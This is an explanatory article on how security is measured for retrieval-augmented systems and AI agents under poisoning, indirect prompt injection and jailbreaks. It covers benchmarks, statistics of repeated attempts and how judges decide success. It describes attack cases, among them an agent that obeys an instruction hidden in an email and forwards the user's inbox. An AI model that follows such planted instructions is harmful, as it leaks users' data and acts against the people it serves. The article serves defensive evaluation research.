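# Measuring the Security of Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic AI Systems Against Adaptive Attackers

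## How retrieval systems and agents are attacked and tested

A large language model is a program that writes text based on its training and what the user types. Many deployed systems also give the model outside documents to read before it answers, or tools to send email, pay bills and edit files. Either way, the model's input then includes text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, and language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data. Anyone who can write some of that text can try to steer the system. Researchers test how often such attempts succeed and usually publish the result as a single percentage, whose meaning depends on the system, the attacker's powers and what the test contains.

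### How a RAG system answers a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question from documents that a search component has just fetched from a collection. The work starts before anyone asks anything. The operator cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar matters get similar lists. The stored lists form the index. When a question $Q$ arrives, an encoder turns it into numbers as well, and the retriever scores every passage $T$ against it, commonly with a dot product:

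$$s(Q,T) = f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages. The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages. Software pastes them into a prompt with the question, and the model uses that prompt to write its answer.

With $k = 5$, a common setting, the model receives five passages out of what may be millions. The score does not depend on who wrote them, so an attacker can exploit it by planting passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes some ways to do this, including editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website that the operator will collect, or, for an insider, adding a file to the company's own collection. It cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. To succeed, a planted passage must rank among the top $k$ for the right question and then change the model's answer.

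### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools over several steps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that, unlike a bare model, an agent keeps state between turns and makes plans. At step $i$, the agent $A$ takes the latest observation and produces an action, $c_i = A(o_{i-1})$. If the action is a tool call, the environment $E$ runs it and returns a new observation, $o_i = E(c_i)$. This loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or runs out of steps.

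*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The agent searches the inbox and finds the email, which contains instructions to summarize the recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. It looks up the user's Slack name and reads the last twenty emails. One of them, sent by an attacker, contains a request to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary as asked, so the user may never notice the attack.

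So every observation $o_i$ is a possible entry point. The agent in this case could hardly have avoided reading the malicious email, because its task was to read emails. A blanket rule against obeying emails would not have helped either, because the user had told the agent to obey one.

### Poisoning, injection and jailbreaking

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the collection a RAG system searches so that the system gives answers the attacker wants. In Zou and colleagues' running example, the planted passage falsely states that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI and contains no command. The model relies on its retrieved context, as designed, and gives the wrong answer.

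Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in content an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. The forwarding request in the inbox is an example. This attack overlaps with planting false claims, because a planted document can carry either. Zou and colleagues tried both on a RAG system. On Natural Questions, a question set paired with a collection of Wikipedia text, passages with instructions succeeded for 62% of target questions and passages with false claims for 97%. On HotpotQA, another question set, the rates were closer, at 93% and 99%.

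*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by the user's role. A jailbreaker is a user who works against the intent of the model's designer, typically to get harmful content, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim. The difference also affects measurement, because a jailbreaker reads every reply and can try again at once, while someone who plants a document usually sees much less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who learns only of the successes, for instance by counting the payments that arrive.

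### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer to each chosen question. This attacker can add a few passages to the collection but cannot read the collection or query the model. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in their white-box setting but not in their black-box setting.

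Small differences in what an attacker knows can substantially change how often an attack succeeds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an injection that addressed the model and the user in general terms, and it succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. The rate was 47.7% when the injection used the correct names for both, but fell to 23.2% when it used the wrong user name.

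The attacker in a paper's experiments is not always the one described in its threat model. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that sits outside the agent and holds back doubtful actions until it has more evidence. The threat model grants the attacker full knowledge of the design, but the adaptive attacker in the experiments sees only whether an attack worked, so the paper describes the resulting success rate as a lower bound.

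### Where a defense can act

The easiest defenses to add change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text with special delimiters so that the model can tell it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Developers can also fine-tune the model on example injections in the hope that it learns to ignore new ones. All three methods depend on the model itself to reject injected instructions.

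A filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that inspects documents, tool results or outputs and flags whatever looks like an attack. Filters also flag harmless text. In Debenedetti and colleagues' early trials, a detector cut the attacker's success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent did much worse at its ordinary work. For RAG, an operator can also check documents before they enter the collection, though few researchers have worked on this. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that start by poisoning the collection, and 56 defense papers, 4 of which describe defenses that act there.

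Rules enforced outside the model still apply when the model follows planted instructions. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. In the inbox case, no rule permits sending email, so ordinary code blocks the forwarding and the user still gets the summary. The rules have to be written, however, and in Progent a language model drafts them from the user's task. They can also stop an attack only if it needs permissions that the user's task doesn't. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

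Labels for these families vary between papers. Hempel and colleagues classify detectors as "model-level" defenses, while Ma and colleagues classify training as "system-level", along with rules on tool calls.

### Two standard tests

The name PoisonedRAG now refers to both an attack and the test that came with it. Zou and colleagues picked 100 factual questions from each of three question sets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For each question, they planted five texts designed to be retrieved and to support the wrong answer. The retriever also fetched five texts per question, so the attacker's texts could fill the whole context. When the model was Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three sets, whose collections ranged from 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Success rates against seven other models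 of that period, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, were mostly around 90% or higher.

AgentDojo did for agents what PoisonedRAG did for retrieval. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every user task meets every attacker goal in its environment, which gives

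$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

security cases. Each is a scenario: one user task paired with one attacker goal. The designers put the planted text in places that the user's task leads the agent to read, so an AgentDojo result leaves out the hurdle of being found, which a PoisonedRAG result includes. Afterwards a program inspects the state of the simulated world to see whether, say, the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

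- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task without the attacker's side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

By these definitions, no scenario can count toward both utility under attack and ASR, so the two cannot add up to more than 100%. Later papers often drop the clause about side effects. In Hempel and colleagues' run of undefended GPT-4.1, utility under attack is 59.8% and ASR is 47.0%, a total of 106.8%. At least 6.8% of the scenarios must therefore have ended like the inbox case, with both the user's task and the attacker's task completed.

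The benchmark has also changed while keeping the same name. Version 1.2.1 has 949 scenarios, according to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. All the added scenarios are in the workspace environment, raising its share of the total from 38% to 59%. Environments differ a lot in difficulty (the original attack succeeded in 92% of Slack scenarios against GPT-4o), so the new mix can shift an average even when no agent has changed.

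Most papers that use AgentDojo still run an attack from 2024. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 with no defense, which leaves little room to show that a defense helps. Ma and colleagues therefore built AutoDojo, which extends AgentDojo with a language model that rewrites the planted text after each failure. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, the PIGuard classifier stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones.

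### A company assistant

A hypothetical case shows how these quantities fit together. A company's assistant answers each staff question from the five internal documents that best match it, and can also send email. The attacker is a supplier who can add one document to the collection through a shared folder. The supplier can guess what staff are likely to ask but cannot read the other documents or see the assistant's replies.

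The company's testers write 200 scenarios, each pairing an employee's request with an attacker goal. In 100 of them, the supplier wants the assistant to give a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for an invoice, and in the other 100 to email an internal document to an outside address. The testers also run the requests without the planted document to measure benign utility.

Suppose that the undefended assistant gives 60 of the false answers and sends 40 of the emails, for an ASR of 100 out of 200, or 50%. The company then adds a rule outside the model that blocks all email to outside addresses. This stops the emails but not the false answers, so the ASR falls to 30%. If the testers had written only email scenarios, the same rule would have reduced the ASR to 0%. Published tests also differ in the harms they cover. Shi and colleagues and Hempel and colleagues both exclude harm that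 lies only in the agent's text from the scope of their defenses. This is a reasonable choice, but readers need to know about it.

### Two numbers that look comparable

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cuts ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that keeps raw sensitive data away from the agent and lets a separate program carry out only approved actions. That system cuts ASR on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%. SecureClaw therefore seems more effective, since both results use the same benchmark and a measure with the same name.

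Its 0.64% is 4 successes in 629 scenarios. Ma and Schmid give a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit such a count reasonably well, of 0.17% to 1.62%. Progent's 1.0% lies inside that interval, so the difference might be due to chance. The two experiments also used different models. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Ma and Schmid used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Progent's rate was higher when other researchers tested it. Ma and Schmid measured 3.82%, and Hempel and colleagues, using GPT-4.1, measured 11.5%. These differences don't mean that anyone made a mistake. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defenses, found no common evaluation procedure among them and warned that even their own results are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

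Before ranking Progent and SecureClaw, a reader would need to know at least:

- which model ran the agent, and how often the attack succeeded on that model with no defense;
- which version of AgentDojo supplied the scenarios;
- which attack the testers used, and whether anyone revised it to beat the defense;
- how many attempts the attacker had at each scenario, and what counted as success;
- how the testers set up the defense, including who approved risky steps (Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every request for wider permissions, as a deliberate worst case);
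- how much ordinary work the defense cost, which for SecureClaw meant a fall in benign utility from 70.10% to 60.82%.

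## What an attack success rate counts

The testers of the company assistant got their 50% by trying each of 200 scenarios once. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some attacks that succeeded would fail on a second run, and vice versa. Ten runs of each scenario would give 2,000 results, and the testers would have to choose how to turn them into a percentage. Published papers choose differently, but call nearly all of the resulting percentages an attack success rate.

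### Four rates from one test

Suppose the attack always works in 40 of the assistant's scenarios, never works in another 40, and works half the time in the remaining 120. With ten attempts at each scenario, the testers should expect roughly these results:

| Rate | What it counts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 50% |
| Per scenario, one try | Scenarios in which a single attempt succeeds | 50% |
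| ASR@10 | Scenarios with at least one success in ten attempts | 80% |
| All of ten | Scenarios in which all ten attempts succeed | 20% |

The per-attempt and one-try rates match because the testers made the same number of attempts at every scenario. If they had instead made ten attempts at each of the 40 easiest scenarios and one at each of the others, about 460 of the 560 attempts would have succeeded, giving a per-attempt rate of 82% even though the assistant and the attack were the same.

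Each of these percentages estimates a probability. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single attempt at scenario $i$ succeeds, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over scenarios. If the attempts at a scenario are independent of each other, then

$$\text{one try} = \mathbb{E}[p_i], \qquad \text{ASR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{all of } k = \mathbb{E}\left[p_i^{\,k}\right].$$

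Which of these rates matters depends on the attacker. ASR@k matters to a thief who can keep sending invoices and needs only one payment to go through. The one-try rate matters to someone who expects to be caught after a failure. Success in every repeat matters to a supplier whose planted document has to mislead every employee who asks, and to a researcher who wants an attack that others can reproduce.

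### The repeated-attempt formula

An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ fails with probability $1-p$. If $k$ attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $k$ times. At least one success is the only alternative, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate how repeated attempts affect the results of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90 attempts ($0.99^{90} \approx 0.40$) and about 98% with 400, even though the attack itself does not improve.

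By the same reasoning, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows. At $p = 50\%$, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. Even an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

### Two systems that both average 1%

The formula holds for one scenario with one value of $p$. Using a benchmark's average rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two systems can both have a one-try rate of 1%, even though every scenario in system A has $p = 1\%$, while in system B the attack always works in 1% of the scenarios and never works in the rest.

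After 100 attempts per scenario, system A has an ASR@100 of about 63%. System B's is still 1%, because repeated attempts at a scenario with $p = 0$ never succeed. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore help A a lot but wouldn't help B, whose operator could instead find the few vulnerable scenarios and fix them.

These are the two extremes. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ bends downward as $p$ grows, so for a given average $\bar p$, spreading the probabilities out can only lower ASR@k:

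$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{ASR@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

A published one-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 between 1% and 63%. Testers have to repeat attempts at the same scenarios and measure how the successes are distributed across them to narrow that range.

Real data lie between the extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. (A harmful request in jailbreak papers corresponds to a scenario here.) The success rate for each request followed the formula closely, but the average over requests rose much more slowly because some requests had a tiny $p$ and remained unbroken long after the others. For most of the models, the share still unbroken shrank roughly as a power of $k$, which means that each doubling of the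 attempts removed about the same fraction of what was left. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which every request broke within the budget and the average rose faster.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this pattern into a forecast. They assume that the $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from how unevenly the successes fall across requests. One of its parameters, $\alpha$, sets the speed of the climb. From $n$ attempts per request, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

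$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If ASR@100 is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 84%.

A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this method predicts that it will never succeed, even though its $p$ may just be very small. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and theirs predicted 89.4%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for the simpler method and 1.7 for theirs. However, the fitted values apply only to a particular attack, model, judge and set of requests, and the experiments covered jailbreaks rather than agents.

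No forecast is necessary if the testers made at least $k$ attempts at every scenario. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the exact share of $k$-attempt subsets that contain a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

and averaging this over scenarios gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@k. One success in 100 attempts, for instance, contributes 10% to ASR@10.

### When attempts depend on each other

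All of this assumes that attempts at a scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable for a program that draws random variations of an attack, but an attacker who reads the results and changes the next attempt breaks the assumption. Let $h_j$ be the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k) = 1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k),$$

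and the repeated-attempt formula is the special case in which every $h_j$ equals $p$.

Suppose an attacker's first ten attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and what the attacker learns from them raises the chance to 10% for each of the next ten. The total chance of success is about 68%. Someone who measured only the early attempts and applied the formula would predict 18% for all twenty. Dependence between attempts can also work against the attacker. If a system always responds to the same text in the same way, sending that text twenty times amounts to one attempt.

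AutoDojo rewrites the planted text after each failure, so each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Its 28.0% success rate against the PIGuard classifier reflects both better attacks and more chances to succeed, and a single percentage can't separate the two.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

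1. An observed ASR describes only the attempts that someone actually made.
2. A claim that one attack is stronger, or one system safer, goes beyond those attempts. It treats the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success.
3. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, the conditions of the attack, and the rule that combines several attempts into one result.
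4. Two ASRs can therefore support such a claim only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own probability well.

They illustrate this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, those figures don't show that the new drug is better. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise, but the two would still measure different things. In practice, most of the dispute is about the third premise, because papers often leave out the combining rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found it missing from much of the accompanying code too.

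Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation keeps the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's randomness. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The original paper reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But it drew 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time, according to the repeated-attempt formula.

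The figures don't show whether varying the settings achieved anything that sampling repeatedly with the same settings would not have. The original comparison did arguably run each method as its inventors intended, and GCG had a fair amount of computation, with 500 optimization steps for each request. The 0.89 also describes a real weakness, since an attacker may well be able to draw 392 responses.

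Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by drawing 49 responses per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others slightly above zero, so the average barely changed while the model became less like system B and more like system A. On the smaller 7B chat model, the one-try rate also rose with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

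They then took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps. Even so, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries to reach 60% has not been shown to work better than sending the plain request 50 times.

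Nguyen and colleagues tested the same idea at a temperature of 0.8. This is the default in a widely used program for running models, so the effect they found doesn't require an unusual setting. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 of their harmful requests when asked once. When they drew 100 answers to each unchanged request, a judge based on the Qwen3 model found at least one success for half of the requests (two cruder judges put the share at 80% and 100%). They recommend giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack gets, and reporting the result next to the one-try baseline.

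Papers sometimes use the same name for different scoring rules, so even a stated rule can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues found at least two rules called "Top-1". If two attack templates each work on half of the requests, with no overlap, the success rate is 100% when a request counts as broken if either template works, but 50% when the paper reports only the better template. Choosing the better template on the same requests used for the final score also biases the result. If 50 templates each had a 10% chance of success on each of 100 requests, the highest score would be around 17%, assuming their results were independent.

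### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters and capitalization had a lower one-try rate than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. Repetition helped the random method more because its chances of success were spread over more of the requests. A comparison therefore needs either a stated number of attempts, $k$, or the whole curve of success rate against $k$.

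Nguyen and colleagues got a larger reversal by changing how many responses two attacks could use. They tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 requests each. On Vicuna, DeepInception, which uses fictional scenarios, succeeded for 32% of the requests with one response each. A rewriting method succeeded for 64%, using five separate searches of up to five revisions. When the researchers allowed each method at most five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%.

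With 50 requests, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 32 and 50 points. Their cause is less clear, because rewriting lost both four of its five starting points and most of its responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two losses. The researchers also ran the whole procedure only once and claim no statistical significance.

### Success in every repeat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied the opposite rule, under which a jailbreak counts only if the judge calls it harmful in all of $k$ evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open models. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text. Raising $k$ from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they tried. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising the prompt, fell from 96%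 to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate stayed the same.

If every PAIR jailbreak had a 96% chance of passing each evaluation, only 66% ($0.96^{10}$) should have passed all ten, but 80% did. This suggests that most of them passed reliably and a minority were borderline. Such differences between cases make the share that passes every evaluation fall more slowly as evaluations are added, just as they make ASR@k rise more slowly as k grows.

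The repeats in this study mainly test the judge's consistency. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict each time, the rates stopped falling as $k$ grew. At a judge temperature of 1.0, the rate of success in all ten repeats was as much as 54 percentage points lower than at zero. Estimating whether an attack will work on the next victim would require a different experiment, one that samples new responses from the model under attack.

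The rates also describe attacks that had been selected by a search. One of the four, Best-of-N, could try 10,000 variants of a request before selecting one. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row during that search, rather than one, raised the final ten-out-of-ten rate by 12 to 30 percentage points across the attacks. So a single published percentage can depend on both criteria, with "at least one success" used to choose the attack and "success every time" used to score it.

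### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A large public test of agents shows how much these rates can differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful, such as marking an important email as read, without revealing the attack in its answer. They made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

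Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The same successes made up 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which is the better choice for a per-attempt rate because the discarded attempts were part of the work.

By that measure the models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other ways of counting give a different picture of the same two models:

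| Rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Successes when the organizers replayed attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable per attempt but only about three times as vulnerable per scenario, because its per-scenario rate had already reached the 100% maximum.

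The participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but this happened in only 35%. Part of the gap may come from participants dividing their effort unevenly among scenarios, but the gap also fits a model that resists completely in some scenarios and poorly in others.

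Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models. CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the data, presents this in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* as a sign of how hard the problem remains. The finding is solid, but with thousands of attempts per model, any system would be expected to fail at least once unless its failure rate were extremely close to zero.

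*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) also reports that successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. But this count includes repeat successes in scenarios that had already been broken, so System B's count would rise in the same straight line even though 99% of its scenarios would never be broken.

The attempts were far from independent. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and for some models successes rose sharply after someone found a reusable template. Success also depended partly on chance, since many successful attacks failed when the organizers reran them on the same model.

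The 0.5% success rate applies only to hostile texts. Dziemian calls it serious for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day, which would be true if all of them were attacks by skilled people who could see the agent's conversation beforehand, as the participants could. The rate probably overstates the success of attackers who can see less of the conversation, but real attackers can keep trying for longer than the participants' three weeks. The organizers asked vendors to switch off their separate filters, so the figures describe models rather than complete products. The figures are also early, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August.

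### Uncertainty in small tests

A test that records no successes hasn't shown that the rate is zero. The usual tool here is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, shrinks to nothing when $\hat p$ is zero, which is exactly where security testers need it.

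When no attack succeeds, the upper Wilson limit reduces to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defenses against injection, reports this limit as 8.8% for its cells of 40 runs. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, two older attacks never succeeded in 144 scenarios against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives an upper limit of 2.6%. If no attack succeeded in the original 629 AgentDojo scenarios, the upper limit would still be 0.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,800 scenarios with no successes.

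Repeating attempts looks like a cheap way to get a large $n$, but it helps less than it seems to. With $N$ scenarios and $m$ independent attempts at each, the variance of the average rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{N\,m}.$$

More attempts per scenario shrink only the second term. The first term reflects which scenarios happened to be in the test, and only more scenarios can reduce it.

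Suppose that testers make 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 12%. But if every attempt succeeded in two scenarios and none did in the other 18, the test effectively contains two successes in 20, and the interval is 3% to 30%. A company that cares only about those 20 scenarios can ignore the variation between scenarios, but most papers' results are meant to generalize to others.

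ASR@k has the same limitation because each scenario counts as one yes or no, however large $k$ is. Claude Opus 4.5 was broken in 13 of 37 scenarios, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 22% to 51%, even though the test used 12,000 attempts. The average error of Feng and colleagues' forecasts also grew with fewer requests, from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.9 with 40.

Published intervals often leave out variation across scenarios and attackers. For agents that call tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, about the width expected from 90,000 independent attempts. However, there were at most 18 scenarios, and a small group of people made most of the attempts. The interval reasonably reflects chance in individual attempts, but it is of little use for predicting how the rate would change with new scenarios or other attackers.

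Monteuuis and colleagues base their intervals on pairs of a prompt and a random seed, the number that starts a random sequence. They report 5,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts in their appendix, but mention a set of 10 prompts when discussing their results. Ten prompts with five seeds each would make 50 pairs, which would explain why the rates they quote are all even percentages. For PAIR's 96% rate, the interval would be about one percentage point wide with 5,000 independent pairs and about 12 points wide with 50. Even the 12-point interval is too narrow, because five runs on the same prompt tend to agree.

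Comparing two attacks on the same scenarios has an advantage over measuring a single rate, because the difficulty of the scenarios affects both attacks. Testers can then look at only the scenarios where the outcomes differ. *Learning to Inject* does this with McNemar's test, which checks whether those differences favor one attack more often than chance would. Suppose two attacks succeed in 30 and 22 of the same 100 scenarios. If the first succeeded everywhere the second did, plus eight more, equally effective attacks would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the first instead succeeded in 28 scenarios where the second failed, and failed in 20 where the second succeeded, equally effective attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The published success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only if the paper releases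 its results for each scenario.

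## Who decides that an attack succeeded

Every rate so far is calculated from a list of attempts that a judge has marked as successes or failures. A judge is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The choice of judge can greatly affect the rate. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to the same answers and got rates from 50% to 100%.

### Matching text

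The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the answer for the attacker's chosen text. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al.) uses this method, so if the planted answer is "Tim Cook" and those words appear anywhere in the reply, the attack counts as a success. The search takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text.

However, string matching ignores what the reply says about the target answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a target answer of "no", which string matching finds inside "I do not know". Zou and colleagues found a reply that said the target answer, John Williams, was right only in an alternate universe. They also found a successful attack that string matching had missed, which can happen when a model rephrases the target answer.

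Such cases were rare in their experiments, and *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports close agreement between string matching and human readers. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a defense and finds the same pattern with string matching as with a model judge, although the defense's lead over its rival was usually larger with the model judge. String matching is probably adequate when a system gives short answers and treats its documents as true. It is less reliable when a defense makes the model discuss conflicting documents, because the model may then mention claims that it doesn't accept.

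### Checking what an agent did

For an agent with tools, a program can check the agent's actions instead of its words. AgentDojo's checks use the record of tool calls and the final state of the simulated world. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five injection benchmarks rely mainly on such yes-or-no checks, which it criticizes as coarse.

Evaluators still have to decide which actions count as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes strict success, in which the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required arguments, from relaxed success, which also includes attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. An attempt to pay the attacker using the wrong account number counts only as a relaxed success. The strict rate is a closer measure of the harm done, while the relaxed rate measures how often the agent obeyed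 the attacker.

An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading, because an agent that is waiting for details can be mistaken for one that resisted the attack. In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default instructions, but the experimenters saw in the records that it often put off financial actions because details were missing. They therefore told the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification.

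In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found faults in two benchmarks' checks. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must send a colleague a summary, and the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. In other tasks, the planted text overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill. Fixing both kinds of fault raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

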